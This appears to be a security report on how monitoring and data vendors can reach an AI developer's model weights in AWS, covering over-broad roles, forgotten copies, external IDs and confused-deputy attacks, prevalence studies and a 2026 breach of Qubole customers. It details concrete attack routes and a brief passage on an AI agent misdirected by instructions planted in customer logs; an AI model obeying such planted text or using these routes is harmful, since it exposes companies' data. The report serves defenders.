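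A vendor can reach the weights indirectly, through a credential it reads in a program's settings, only if the credential still works and its owner has access to the weights. Programs that run on AWS can use roles instead of long-lived keys, leaving no key in their settings for a vendor to read. The indirect route is open mainly where engineers have kept such keys, often because a program predates the use of roles or runs partly outside AWS.

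The credential may also be for another company's service. If a developer keeps a private copy of a model on Hugging Face, a token in a container's settings may be enough to download it, and AWS's policies don't apply to that download.

### A worked example

Tarn is an invented AI developer with three AWS accounts. It uses the research account for experiments, the training account for large training runs, and the serving account to answer users' requests with finished models. Tarn hires a monitoring vendor and creates a vendor role with ReadOnlyAccess in the research account and another in the serving account. It creates no vendor role in the training account, which it regards as its most sensitive. Tarn has set no organisation-wide limits.

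The weights are in three buckets:

- `tarn-research`, in the research account, holds the models that researchers are working on. The files use the AWS-managed key `aws/s3`, and the bucket policy allows only the researchers' role.
- `tarn-checkpoints`, in the training account, holds checkpoints from large runs. The files use S3's default key. The bucket policy lets the whole research account read them, like the policy shown above.
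- `tarn-releases`, in the serving account, holds finished models. Since March it has used a customer-managed key with the standard key policy. The bucket has no policy of its own.

The vendor role in the research account can read files in `tarn-research`. The bucket policy appears to list the only permitted reader, which isn't the vendor role. But the role's own policy allows `s3:Get*` everywhere, which is enough when the role and bucket are in the same account and no policy explicitly denies the request. Tarn has also turned on KMS encryption, but this doesn't stop the vendor because every identity in the account that uses S3 can use the `aws/s3` key.

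A request from the same role to `tarn-checkpoints` crosses accounts, so both accounts must allow it. In the research account, ReadOnlyAccess allows it. In the training account, the bucket policy allows anyone the research account permits. S3's default key requires no separate permission, so the vendor can read the checkpoints. The bucket policy doesn't let the vendor list the files, so it needs their exact names, but checkpoint names commonly appear in logs and job settings that ReadOnlyAccess lets it read. The vendor role in the serving account cannot read this bucket, because the bucket policy doesn't give that account access.

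The vendor role in the serving account has the S3 permission for `tarn-releases` but can't decrypt its objects, because neither the key's policy nor ReadOnlyAccess grants it `kms:Decrypt`. The vendor role in the research account doesn't have S3 access to the bucket, because no bucket policy allows access from another account.

An intruder could still reach the finished models through the vendor role in the serving account. A small program in that account copies each new release onto the serving machines. It runs in a container, and the engineer who wrote it put a long-lived access key for a user named `publisher` in the container's settings. That user can read `tarn-releases` and decrypt its files. An intruder who controlled the vendor role could read the key and use it to download the models.

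### The copies that people forget

Tarn's three buckets are the ones its engineers would mention if someone asked where the weights are. There are other copies.

When Tarn switched `tarn-releases` to a customer-managed key in March, the models already in the bucket stayed under S3's default key. AWS warns that a new default does not change existing files. The vendor role in the serving account can read those older releases directly. Tarn can fix this with a bulk job that copies each file back into the same bucket under the new key, and a single job can process billions of files. If the bucket keeps old versions, each copy becomes a new version and the earlier one remains under the old key. `s3:Get*` covers earlier versions too, so Tarn would also have to delete them.

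Evaluation copies are another problem. Before a launch, an engineer in the serving account who has permission to decrypt the new release copies it to a bucket named `tarn-eval` to test its speed and accuracy. Unless the engineer specifies a key, S3 encrypts the copy with the bucket's default key, and nobody has changed that default. The company's most carefully protected model now has a readable copy in the same account, which may stay there for months after the tests finish.

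Whether the vendor role can read a backup depends on how it is stored. Tarn moves old checkpoints to `tarn-archive`, a bucket in the research account, using an S3 archive class whose files must be restored before anyone can read them. ReadOnlyAccess does not include `s3:RestoreObject`, so the vendor role cannot restore them itself. If an engineer restores a checkpoint for a week to compare it with a newer one, the vendor role can read it that week. Some S3 archive classes need no restoring, and the vendor role could read files in those at any time.

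Backups in AWS Backup, a service that stores copies in a protected vault, are safer from this role because ReadOnlyAccess lets the vendor see which backups exist but not restore them. The vendor can also list disk snapshots, but the policy's May 2026 text doesn't grant permission to read their contents.

The table shows the state of each copy and one change that closes the route to it.

| Copy | Key | Can the vendor read it? | One change that closes the route |
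|---|---|---|---|
| `tarn-research` | AWS-managed, `aws/s3` | Yes, from the research account | Add an explicit deny for the vendor role to the bucket policy |
| `tarn-checkpoints` | S3's default | Yes, from the research account | Allow the researchers' role in the bucket policy instead of the whole account |
| `tarn-releases`, since March | Customer-managed | Not directly, but through the key for `publisher` | Delete the access key and give the program a role |
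| `tarn-releases`, before March | S3's default | Yes, from the serving account | Re-encrypt the files with the customer-managed key, leaving no old versions |
| `tarn-eval` | S3's default | Yes, from the serving account | Delete the copy when the tests end |
| `tarn-archive` | S3's default | Only while a restored copy exists | Add an explicit deny for the vendor role to the bucket policy |

Other changes would also work, but some have side effects. If Tarn moved `tarn-checkpoints` to a customer-managed key, the vendor could no longer read files encrypted with that key. The researchers would also lose access to those files until Tarn allowed them in the key's policy and gave their role permission to use the key.

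Tarn could instead attach an explicit deny on reading S3 files to both vendor roles, which would close every route in the table except the one through `publisher`. The deny would keep working when AWS adds permissions to ReadOnlyAccess, because a deny overrides any allow. It would leave the container settings readable, and it would not cover container images or S3 Express buckets, which use other permissions. Tarn would also need to check whether the vendor collects logs from a bucket, since a deny on all files would stop that too.

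## External IDs: what they stop and what they do not

A vendor usually enters all its customers' accounts from one AWS account of its own, so its software has to keep track of which role belongs to which customer. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains how one customer could exploit this arrangement to reach another's account. A confused deputy is a trusted party, here the vendor, that someone tricks into using its access for a person not entitled to it.

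### How the trick works

AWS's example again uses the invented vendor Example Corp. The version below makes Tarn, the AI developer from the previous section, the first customer.

1. Tarn sets up a vendor role for Example Corp in the usual way, but leaves the external ID out of the trust policy.
2. Another company signs up with Example Corp. When the website asks for the ARN of its role, it enters Tarn's.
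3. Example Corp's software calls AssumeRole with Tarn's ARN. The request comes from the account that Tarn trusts, so AWS returns credentials. Example Corp now works on Tarn's account for the other company.

The other company needs only a login at the vendor and Tarn's ARN, which consists mainly of an account number and a role name. AWS doesn't consider ARNs secret. Praetorian found account numbers and role names in public documentation, source code, screenshots and slides. Some vendors tell every customer to use the same role name, so only the account number is left to find. People can also guess role names, and the failed guesses show up in the guesser's logs, not the victim's.

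How much the other company learns depends first on what the vendor's product shows its users. Praetorian rates the problem as low to medium risk if the vendor reads only metadata and billing, and as probably critical if the vendor can read or write files in S3. A rival using a cost dashboard might see how many GPU machines Tarn rents, while one using a data platform might open Tarn's checkpoints. Praetorian adds that a common type of flaw in the vendor's website could let an attacker bypass the product's interface and use everything the role permits, which can include reading model weights if the role has ReadOnlyAccess.

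### How the external ID prevents it

Bean's *How to Use External ID When Granting Access to Your AWS Resources* describes the external ID as the vendor's way of specifying which customer it is acting for. External IDs are usually long random strings.

When Tarn signs up, Example Corp's software generates the ID 12345 and saves it in Tarn's customer record, where it also keeps the role's ARN. Tarn's trust policy requires that ID, and the software reads both values from the record for every AssumeRole call. AWS checks the ID only during that call, and the credentials it returns work without the ID until they expire.

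If the other company enters Tarn's ARN, Example Corp's software sends the ID from that company's record, 67890, and AWS refuses the request. The other company can't change the ID that Example Corp sends, and it can't edit Tarn's trust policy.

*Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, gives a short proof that external IDs work. Suppose the other company got into Tarn's account through the vendor. The vendor must then have sent Tarn's ID while serving the other company. Either its login system mistook the other company for Tarn, or the two customers had the same ID. The vendor therefore can't be tricked this way if the trust policy requires the ID and the vendor identifies its customers correctly and never gives two of them the same ID.

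The proof also explains why the vendor should generate the ID. Only the vendor knows all its customers' IDs, so only the vendor can make sure that they differ.

### Why AWS does not treat it as a secret

Anyone with permission to view an AWS role can see its external ID, unlike the secret part of an access key, which nobody can view again after AWS creates the key. The ID also appears in plain text in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. A security scanner that reviews a customer's roles can therefore see the external IDs of the customer's other vendors.

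This does no harm if the vendor's system is well built. The other company could learn that Tarn's ID is 12345, but Example Corp's website gives it nowhere to enter that ID. Panther, a security-monitoring vendor, tells its customers that external IDs must be unique but need not be secret or hard to guess.

Praetorian disagrees, and tells vendors to treat the ID like a private key, keep it out of their logs and stop displaying it once the connection works, because many vendors make mistakes that let the role's ARN and external ID together work much like a password. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*, which describes how the security product DisruptOps protects its customers, falls in between. It calls the ID a shared secret, which DisruptOps hides in the setup template, but says that exposure shouldn't matter if the vendor's platform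 has no place to enter someone else's ID.

AWS's guidance on external IDs is inconsistent. It says only the customer and the vendor should know the ID, suggests using an invoice number and warns against anything guessable. Further down the same page, it says the ID isn't meant to be secret and a customer account number will do. An account number is enough if the vendor assigns the IDs, but a poor choice if customers can set their own. Customers can't easily tell which kind of vendor they have, so they are better off with a long random ID, which takes the vendor almost no effort to generate.

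### Five ways it fails

The table shows what happens under different setups when the other company enters Tarn's ARN on the vendor's website.

| Setup | ID the vendor sends | ID Tarn's role requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67890 | 12345 | AWS refuses |
| No external ID in the trust policy | 67890 | None | AWS returns credentials |
| Customers choose their own IDs | 12345, typed in by the other company | 12345 | AWS returns credentials |
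| All customers have the same ID | 12345 | 12345 | AWS returns credentials |
| Website locks the ID but the server accepts changes | 12345, altered on the way to the server | 12345 | AWS returns credentials |

AWS ignores an external ID that the role's trust policy doesn't require. This mistake is easy to overlook because the vendor's requests still succeed and the product works normally. A customer might leave out this requirement when creating the role by hand, or an engineer might delete it later while fixing a fault.

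**Some vendors let the customer choose the external ID.** According to Praetorian, they allow this mainly to please companies with 50 or more AWS accounts, which want to use one ID for all of them. DisruptOps received the same request and refused it. Dileepan and McDowell point out in *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others* that a customer who can supply the ID can also supply someone else's. The attacker still has to find the victim's ID, but that may be easy if most customers keep the vendor's suggested default. None of the vendor websites that Praetorian examined limited the number of guesses.

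Some vendors have closed this gap. Aqua, a cloud-security company, accepts only IDs in a standard random format and doesn't let customers choose their own. Trend Micro's *Manage an AWS account external ID*, from the instructions for its Deep Security product, notes that customers who connected their accounts earlier may still have an ID they defined themselves. Long-standing customers should check old roles even if the vendor's current setup is sound.

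If the vendor gives every customer the same external ID, the ID it sends always matches the one each customer's trust policy requires, so the condition does nothing to keep customers apart.

Sharing one ID across a single company's accounts is less serious but still risky. If Tarn used the same ID in its research and serving accounts, anyone who could view roles in the research account would also know the serving account's ID, and could use it through a vendor that lets customers enter IDs. AWS recommends a separate ID for each AWS account, but Trend Micro's Deep Security uses one for all of a customer's accounts.

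**The website restricts changes to the ID, but the server doesn't.** Some vendors displayed the ID as fixed text, but the browser still sent it with the rest of the form, and the server saved whatever value it received. Others locked the ID on the setup form but left it editable on the form for changing an existing connection. A customer can't rule out the first error by looking at the website. Praetorian advises vendors to leave the ID out of these requests.

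**The vendor never tests the role.** A vendor can check whether a customer's role requires the external ID by requesting access without it. If AWS returns credentials, the role is open to a confused deputy attack. AWS tells vendors not to store the role's identifier until the customer has corrected the policy. Datadog Security Labs suggests repeating the test on a schedule, because a role that was safe at first can change.

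NCC Group notes that AWS sets no upper limit on how long a policy change can take to apply, so requests may fail at first for that reason alone. A refused request without the external ID is therefore informative only if a request with the right ID succeeds. A request with no ID also fails to detect a trust policy that accepts any ID, for example through a wildcard, but sending a wrong ID as well would detect it.

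In 2020, Praetorian found that about half of 90 vendors mishandled external IDs. It also found that, as a second safeguard, many vendors refused to register an AWS account that another customer had already registered, which usually blocked the trick. DisruptOps does this too. The safeguard stops working when a customer leaves the vendor, because someone else can then register the account, and the role often remains in it. If that role has no external ID condition, an attacker can register it. But if the role requires a unique ID, the vendor gives the attacker a different one, and AWS refuses the request.

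### The flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud

Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson, instructors at the security-training organisation SANS, found a confused deputy problem in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security scanner that also covers AWS accounts. They reported it to Microsoft on 7 February 2024. A month later Microsoft rated it Critical and paid them a bounty. SANS described the case in August 2024.

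The fault was in a setup template that Microsoft had published on GitHub, according to *Unauthorized Access to AWS Account Findings in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (2024), an entry in a database of cloud vulnerabilities. Customers ran the template to create the AWS resources that Defender needed to scan their accounts. In the rare cases where a customer had used this template, outsiders could have obtained Defender's findings about the customer's account "under certain, limited circumstances". The entry dates the exposure to before 7 March 2024 and lists no known exploitation. Evans (2024), in *Critical Vulnerability Spotted in Microsoft Defender*, describes the exposure in nearly the same words. The database credits a contributor called BrandonE, presumably Evans, so it doesn't independently confirm his account, although Microsoft's rating and bounty suggest that the company accepted it.

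The flaw as described would have exposed Defender's findings but not the customer's files, such as model weights. Those findings list the account's security mistakes, which would help an attacker break in.

According to Microsoft's *Authentication architecture for AWS connectors*, Defender enters AWS accounts with a token signed by Entra ID instead of an ordinary AssumeRole call. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials. SANS points out that external IDs don't work with the AWS operation for this exchange, `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, so the trust policy has to check something else that identifies the customer, such as the session name or a field in the token.

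SANS demonstrates this with a deliberately insecure scanner. Alice connects her AWS account, and the scanner lists her stored files. Eve then logs in under her own name, enters Alice's account number and gets the same list. The scanner names each session after the logged-in user, so Alice can fix the problem herself by changing her trust policy to accept only sessions named `cdim_alice`. AWS then refuses Eve's sessions, which are named `cdim_eve`. This works only because the scanner sets the name and Eve can't change it.

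Microsoft now lists four checks that AWS makes before it accepts Defender's token. Three cover the application that the token is for, the signature and the certificate behind the signature. The token could pass all three even if Defender made a request for the wrong customer. The fourth is a set of conditions on the role, which Microsoft says "prevent other Microsoft identities from using the same role". Microsoft doesn't specify which values these conditions check, so a customer has to read the trust policy to learn how its role distinguishes between Defender customers.

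### Buckets that vendors and AWS services read directly

Some vendors, including some experiment trackers, read a bucket through its resource policy instead of assuming a role, so there is no external ID to check. If another customer entered the name of Tarn's bucket, the vendor's software would need some other way to establish whose bucket it was.

AWS's own services can be confused deputies too. If a bucket policy lets a service read files and sets no further condition, it allows the service's requests no matter which AWS customer set them up. In one of AWS's example policies, AppStream, a service for streaming desktop applications, may read a bucket only for one named group of AppStream machines. Other conditions can limit a service to requests on behalf of one account or organisation, and a company can apply such a limit to all its buckets with a resource control policy. A developer should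 check any bucket that holds weights for service permissions without such a condition.

### When the vendor itself is the problem

The external ID helps AWS distinguish between the vendor's customers. It can't show whether the vendor still controls its systems. The vendor has to store every customer's ID in a form its software can read, because the software sends the ID with each AssumeRole call. Praetorian notes that the vendor's CloudTrail logs also contain every customer's role ARN and external ID.

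An intruder who controls the identity that the vendor uses to enter customers' accounts, and who has found the external IDs, can enter those accounts too. An intruder who controls the vendor's application may not need to look for the IDs, because the application adds them automatically. External IDs can still slow down someone who has stolen only an AWS credential, as long as the IDs are random and that credential doesn't give access to the vendor's database or logs.

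A dishonest employee of the vendor may have the same access as an intruder. Datadog Security Labs advises vendors to watch for a person using the identity that normally only the vendor's software uses. Customers have to rely on the vendor to do this because they cannot see its internal logs.

The vendor also sends the right ID when someone uses a customer's stolen login on the vendor's website, because the request appears to come from that customer. The security of Tarn's AWS account therefore depends partly on its login to a monitoring dashboard.

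Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a newer version of the problem, in which an AI agent with access to a company's systems can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or email. If a vendor used such an agent to read its customers' logs, text planted in Tarn's logs could misdirect the agent while it was working for Tarn. The external ID would be correct, so it would not stop the agent from misusing the role.

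| Threat | What the external ID does |
|---|---|
| Malicious fellow customer | Stops the trick if the trust policy requires the ID and the vendor generates a different one for each customer |
| Leaked role name | Makes the name useless on the vendor's website, under the same conditions. Outside the vendor, the name is no use anyway, because the trust policy admits only the vendor's account |
| Stolen customer login at the vendor | Nothing, because the vendor sends the right ID |
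| Breached vendor | Slows down an intruder who has the vendor's AWS identity but not the IDs. Does nothing against one who controls the vendor's application |
| Dishonest vendor employee | Nothing if the employee can use the vendor's AWS identity and look up the IDs |

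## How often external IDs and scoping are missing

External IDs do little once someone breaks into a vendor. The damage then depends on scoping, which means limiting a role to the permissions and resources it needs. Several security companies have measured how often customers and vendors get external IDs and scoping wrong, and their main figures range from 2% to 82%, largely because some counted vendors, some counted roles, and some counted customers with at least one misconfigured role.

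### Missing and mishandled external IDs

In 2020, Praetorian tested 90 vendors, from new startups to billion-dollar companies, that use roles to access their customers' AWS accounts. At 37% of them, the website handled external IDs wrongly. At another 15%, the website looked correct but the server accepted an altered ID, bringing the total to 52%, or about 47 vendors.

When testers could change an ID, they opened a second account with the vendor to see whether another safeguard, such as a rule against registering the same AWS account twice, stopped the attack. Praetorian doesn't make clear whether the 52% includes vendors that had such a safeguard. If the figure excludes them, more than 52% mishandled the ID itself.

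Praetorian found many of the 90 vendors while working for clients, so they weren't a random sample. Most sold cloud security, and many had paid for security testing for years, so a customer can't assume that a security vendor gets external IDs right. Praetorian tried to contact every vendor that failed, and some have probably fixed the fault since. It named none of them, so customers can't use the study to check whether their own vendors failed.

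*State of Cloud Security* (2024), by the monitoring company Datadog, looked at the customers' side instead, using data from September 2024 on thousands of organisations that use Datadog's products. It identified vendor roles on AWS by comparing the accounts named in trust policies with a list of accounts that belong to known software vendors. Only 2% of the vendor roles had a trust policy that didn't require an external ID.

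Both results can be true. If a vendor lets customers choose their own IDs, and every customer adds the chosen ID to its trust policy, Praetorian would count the vendor as a failure, while Datadog would count all of those roles as protected. Together, the two studies suggest that customers rarely leave the ID out, but that vendors often mishandled it, at least in 2020. Customers probably do well because the vendors' setup templates add the condition for them.

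The 2% probably underestimates how many roles are open to the trick. A role passes Datadog's test even if the vendor gives every customer the same ID. The test also accepts `StringLike`, a comparison that allows wildcards, so a trust policy that admits any ID can pass. A few roles in the 2% may be safe for other reasons, such as the vendor refusing to register an AWS account twice, but they are unlikely to outnumber the vulnerable roles that the test misses.

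### Roles with too much access

Soon after the 2020 SolarWinds breach, Wiz published the most alarming figures, from a study of more than 1,300 AWS accounts and more than 40 of the most popular vendors.

- 82% of companies gave vendors wide read access.
- 76% had at least one vendor that could take over the whole account.
- 25% of vendors asked for ReadOnlyAccess by default.

For the 82% figure, Wiz uses the phrase "highly privileged roles" in its summary and "wide read access" in the body of the article. The second phrase is more specific and is probably what Wiz measured. Wiz doesn't give the number of companies. The 1,300 accounts may belong to far fewer than 1,300 companies, so each percentage may rest on a smaller sample than it seems to.

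Wiz worked out each vendor role's effective permissions, which are what the role can do after AWS applies explicit denies, permission boundaries and organisation-wide limits. It also looked for permissions that let a role gain further powers. More than 10% of the vendors had `iam:PutRolePolicy`, as Spot did. Three had unrestricted `lambda:AddPermission`, which can give a vendor control over every Lambda function in the account, along with the permissions those functions have.

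These checks make the study more careful than a search for risky policies by name. However, Wiz judged each vendor by the default permissions it saw across several customers, so that one customer's mistake wouldn't count against the vendor. A customer that had narrowed a vendor's role may therefore still count as exposed. The error is probably small if most customers keep the defaults, as they did with New Relic and Spot.

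When Wiz showed its customers the results, over 90% of their security teams said they hadn't known that a vendor had such powerful permissions. Wiz doesn't report how many teams it asked, and this wasn't a neutral survey, because the teams had just seen a security company's findings about their own accounts. But their answer is plausible, since the name "ReadOnlyAccess" doesn't indicate that the policy covers file contents.

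Datadog reported a much lower figure for 2024. It found that 10% of vendor integrations were "dangerously overprivileged", meaning that the vendor could read all the data in the account or take the account over. Wiz looked for roughly the same two dangers but reported the share of companies affected rather than the share of integrations.

Datadog doesn't publish the exact permissions that made a vendor role overprivileged, but it does publish a list for a separate finding in the same study, on virtual machines with excessive access to data. If it used the same list for vendors, a role with ReadOnlyAccess would count as overprivileged, but one with only SecurityAudit or ViewOnlyAccess would not. A role that can list and share every disk snapshot would also count, so the 10% would include some disk scanners. A role that can read files in only one named bucket would not count, whatever the bucket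 contains.

The same study found that more than 18% of customers' own virtual machines were overprivileged. Its definition of overprivileged also covers permissions to move from one machine to another, so the comparison with vendor roles is rough. Still, the figure suggests that customers were at least as careless about their own programs' permissions as about their vendors'.

The most recent figure is from Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), which reports that 53% of organisations have "external accounts capable of assuming critical excessive permissions". Tenable's summary of the report presents this as a supply-chain risk but doesn't define "external accounts" or describe the sample. The accounts could belong to consultants, business partners or sister companies as well as software vendors. Until the definition is clear, the 53% is best read as an upper estimate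 for vendors alone, based on Tenable's own standard of what is excessive.

Tenable also reports that 18% of organisations have overly permissive roles that AWS's AI services can assume. Unlike the 53%, this figure concerns AWS's own services, not outside vendors.

### Later editions of the Datadog study

Datadog repeats its study every year, which could have shown whether vendor roles are getting better. Its October 2025 announcement of the next edition, which again sampled thousands of organisations, covers data perimeters, old access keys and companies with several AWS accounts (Datadog, 2025). None of the six main findings listed in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) is about vendor roles. In *Cloud security advances as ageing credentials put firms at risk* (Mitchell, 2025), Roz Gregory, who runs Datadog's business in Australia and New Zealand,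 mentions "the potential of overprivileged third-party integrations" but gives no number.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November 2026, has five findings and again none on vendor roles. The closest is that 55% of organisations now use some form of data perimeter, up from 40% a year earlier. That is weak evidence about vendor access, because an organisation counts if even one of its policies contains a suitable condition. The later summaries therefore do not update the 2024 figures for external IDs and overprivileged roles, which are now two years old.

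### From a share of roles to a share of companies

If a company has ten vendor roles, a single insecure one is enough to expose its data. Comparing a share of roles with a share of companies therefore requires an estimate of how many companies have at least one insecure role.

Datadog found a mean of 10.2 vendor roles per organisation and a median of 3. If each role independently had a 10% chance of being overprivileged, an organisation with three roles would have about a 27% chance of having at least one overprivileged role (1 − 0.9³).

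For *n* roles, the formula is 1 − 0.9^n, which gives about 66% for 10.2 roles. For the 2% of roles without an external ID, 0.98 replaces 0.9.

| Number used in the formula | At least one overprivileged | At least one without an external ID |
|---|---|---|
| 3 roles (median) | 27% | 6% |
| 10.2 roles (mean) | 66% | 19% |
| 2 vendors (median) | 19% | 4% |
| 2.4 vendors (mean) | 22% | 5% |

The rows for vendors matter because the roles are almost certainly not independent. Datadog's averages are 10.2 roles and 2.4 vendors, or about four roles per vendor. A company with several AWS accounts usually creates a vendor's role in each of them from the same template, so if one role has ReadOnlyAccess, the others probably do too. If all of a vendor's roles are either good or bad together, the number of vendors is the better input to the formula, and the estimate at the mean drops from 66% to 22%.

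Bad roles can also cluster in particular companies. The mean number of vendor roles per organisation is far above the median because a few organisations have a great many. An invented group of ten companies, nine with 3 vendor roles each and one with 75, matches both of Datadog's numbers, with a mean of 10.2 and a median of 3. Ten of the group's 102 roles, or about 10%, are overprivileged.

The ten could all belong to the large company, in which case only one company in ten has a problem, or they could be spread one per company, in which case all ten companies do. The published figures fit both cases, so we can't tell from them how many companies are exposed. The percentages in the table are only illustrations.

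If Datadog took its percentages across all the roles in its sample, then at 10.2 roles per organisation, the 10% that are overprivileged average about one per organisation, and the 2% without an external ID average about one for every five organisations. These averages are the same whether the roles are spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations.

The formula also helps explain why Wiz's 82% is so much higher. Wiz found a mean of 5.2 vendors with roles per company, more than twice the 2.4 that Datadog found, and only 4% of companies had no outside software. With 5.2 vendors and Datadog's 10%, the formula gives 42%. To reach 82%, about 28% of vendors would need wide read access, which is close to the 25% that asked for ReadOnlyAccess in Wiz's study.

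The two studies differ in both the number of vendors per company and the share of vendors with broad access. Some of this may be real improvement between about 2021 and 2024, if vendors responded to warnings like Wiz's and asked for less access. But the studies also covered different customers, and Wiz's may have been larger companies with more vendors. Datadog also counted only roles that trust accounts on its list of known vendors, so it missed small or new vendors. Neither study has the data to separate these explanations.

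### How one company would count

Tarn, the invented AI developer, illustrates how little these measures reveal about model weights. In one version of the company, the monitoring vendor described earlier has ReadOnlyAccess in the research and serving accounts. In the other, Tarn has no monitoring vendor but has hired a data platform whose role can read only one bucket, `tarn-checkpoints`. Both vendors' roles require an external ID.

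| Measure | Monitoring vendor with ReadOnlyAccess | Data platform limited to the checkpoints bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Praetorian, 52% of vendors | Depends on the vendor's website | Depends on the vendor's website |
| Wiz, 82% of companies | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Datadog, 10% of integrations | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Datadog, 2% of roles | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Can the vendor read model weights? | Yes, some of them | Yes, every checkpoint |

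Studies that look at permissions would count the data platform's role as well scoped because it reaches one bucket out of many, but it may be the more dangerous of the two roles for an AI developer. These studies can also overstate risk, because they count a vendor role with ReadOnlyAccess as overprivileged even if the company keeps all its weights in another account or under a customer-managed key that the vendor can't use.

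### Who did the measuring, and what they left out

All of these figures come from companies that sell security products or services and that gain if customers worry about vendor access. Wiz ends its article with an offer of a free scan. Some of these companies also have the kind of access they measure. Wiz connects to its customers' clouds, and Tafani-Dereeper describes how customers can connect Datadog to all the accounts in their organisation at once.

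That second interest may have the opposite effect, since a vendor has little reason to choose a definition that classes its own role as dangerous. Datadog doesn't report whether it counted its own roles. It presumably examines customers' accounts through a role of its own, so many organisations in the sample probably had at least one Datadog role. If Datadog counted these roles and they were well configured, they would have lowered both the 10% and the 2%.

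The samples also consist of paying customers, who may be more careful than average or may have bought a cloud-security product because their accounts were poorly managed. Datadog publishes its sampling dates and its test for external IDs, so other researchers can repeat that part of the work on different customers. Wiz names several vendors and the permissions they asked for, which makes those examples easy to check, but a reader can't reproduce its 82% figure.

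The counts of roles also leave out several other ways in which vendors get access.

- **Access keys.** Praetorian excluded vendors that accept only keys, and the other counts of vendor access cover roles. Datadog found that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, but it doesn't separate keys that customers gave to vendors from keys that they use themselves.
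- **Bucket policies.** A vendor that reads a bucket through the bucket's own policy has no role to count.
- **Roles that trust a token.** Microsoft Defender for Cloud enters AWS accounts with a signed token, so its role wouldn't match a list of vendors' AWS accounts.
- **Other clouds.** The vendor figures cover AWS. Wiz wrote that it saw similar problems on Azure and Google Cloud but gave no numbers.

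A developer with few vendor roles could therefore still have given several vendors access.

Praetorian, Wiz and Datadog published no separate figures for AI developers, and their samples may not resemble such companies. AI developers have extra vendors for labelling, experiment tracking and managed training, and many of these products read single buckets, which the definitions above don't cover. Young companies may also run everything in one AWS account, where a single ReadOnlyAccess role reaches every bucket. But the largest developers have security teams and know that their weights are a target, so they may scope vendor roles more tightly than the average customer. These are guesses based on how the products work, and a survey of AI developers' trust and permissions policies would test them.

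Counts of weak roles don't measure how often anyone misuses one. TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting* reports that 21% of the cloud intrusions Google tracked in 2025 involved a compromised third party that the victim trusted. Google's examples are thefts of OAuth tokens, which let one online service act inside another. The thieves used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. These cases didn't involve misused AWS roles, so comparing the 21% with the 10% or the 82% doesn't show how likely a badly scoped role is to lead to a break-in.

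## What happened when vendors were breached

In October 2026 an intruder entered the vendor roles described in Sentra's *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer’s Data Exposed* (2026), using the correct external ID each time. The roles belonged to companies that used the data platform Qubole. Their trust policies all required an external ID, so the companies had been careful by one of Datadog's measures, which counted vendor roles without that requirement.

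Sentra, a data-security company, noticed the intrusion in several of its customers' accounts and told Wiz, and the two investigated with Mandiant, a breach-response company. Sentra published its report on 9 November, as did Morrow and colleagues at Wiz. Sentra and Wiz both sell products meant to catch such intrusions, and each saw only part of the campaign. But their reports agree on the main facts, and Morrow and colleagues list the network addresses and identities that the intruder used, so any Qubole customer can check its own logs for them.

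### From one role to all of them

Qubole's software uses roles in its customers' AWS accounts to manage machines and reach stored files, as Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) explains.

The earliest requests that Morrow and colleagues traced date from 14 October, when someone called AssumeRole on customers' roles from an IP address belonging to Mullvad, a VPN service that hides its users' locations. The caller was signed in as an IAM user in the AWS account from which Qubole's platform normally enters its customers' accounts. In the affected accounts, Morrow and colleagues saw no activity by that user other than the intruder's. From 15 October, most of the activity came from a server rented from the hosting company OVH.

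On 18 October the intruder started using another IAM user in the same Qubole account, one that Qubole's own software also uses for ordinary work from machines inside AWS. The same day, roles at several customers were entered in quick succession from a new Mullvad address. The activity ended on 26 October.

According to Sentra's account, which covers the customers' side, the intruder first tried the credentials on one low-value role, looked around quietly and took thousands of customer-profile files. Then, within minutes, they entered every role that trusted Qubole, at about a second per role, and started bulk downloads that ran for days. Finally, they connected from a different VPN address and took backups of production databases.

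It isn't clear where the unfamiliar IAM user came from. The intruder may have created it, which would mean they had administrator powers in Qubole's account, or it may have been an old user that Qubole no longer needed. In either case, a trust policy that allowed only the user behind Qubole's ordinary traffic would have blocked the intruder's requests during the first four days. It wouldn't have blocked the requests the intruder made as the usual user from 18 October, and the intruder might have switched to that user sooner if the earlier requests had been blocked.

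### The right external ID every time

Every AssumeRole request that Morrow and colleagues attributed to the intruder carried an external ID and succeeded. They may have found no failures partly because AWS records refusals of such requests in the caller's logs, so any failed attempts may be visible only to Qubole.

A request that carries an external ID doesn't prove that the role required one, because AWS ignores an ID that the trust policy doesn't check. But Sentra says that every Qubole role it examined required an external ID and that the intruder gave the right one each time. The intruder therefore had the IDs as well as the AWS credentials. They could have found the IDs in Qubole's database or CloudTrail logs, but this is a guess. Sentra also found that the intruder copied external IDs from Secrets Manager inside victims' accounts. Those may have helped with other roles, but they can't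 explain the first entry.

The external IDs didn't malfunction, since they only keep a vendor's customers apart.

### Roles that nobody was using

In most of the accounts that Morrow and colleagues examined, the intruder's requests were the only AssumeRole activity from Qubole's account in October. A month without other activity is weak evidence that a company has abandoned a product, since a quarterly job could leave the same record. Sentra's records, which go back further, show that the Qubole roles at its customers had been dormant since the spring. Before the attack, Sentra had flagged one of these roles as unused for months but still able to reach sensitive data.

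According to Wiz, many of the companies had stopped using Qubole but left the trust policy in place. They could have deleted those roles without affecting their own work.

Sentra saw no normal Qubole activity during the intrusion and concluded that every session was the intruder's. Morrow and colleagues say this only of a majority of accounts, so some victims were probably still paying customers. Those customers could not have deleted the role without giving up the product.

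### What the intruder took

Once inside an account, the intruder listed its resources, including machines, databases, encryption keys, other roles and S3 buckets. The victims' logs recorded the intruder's session names, such as `quiam-enum` and `quiam-scope-full`, which ended with a description of the task.

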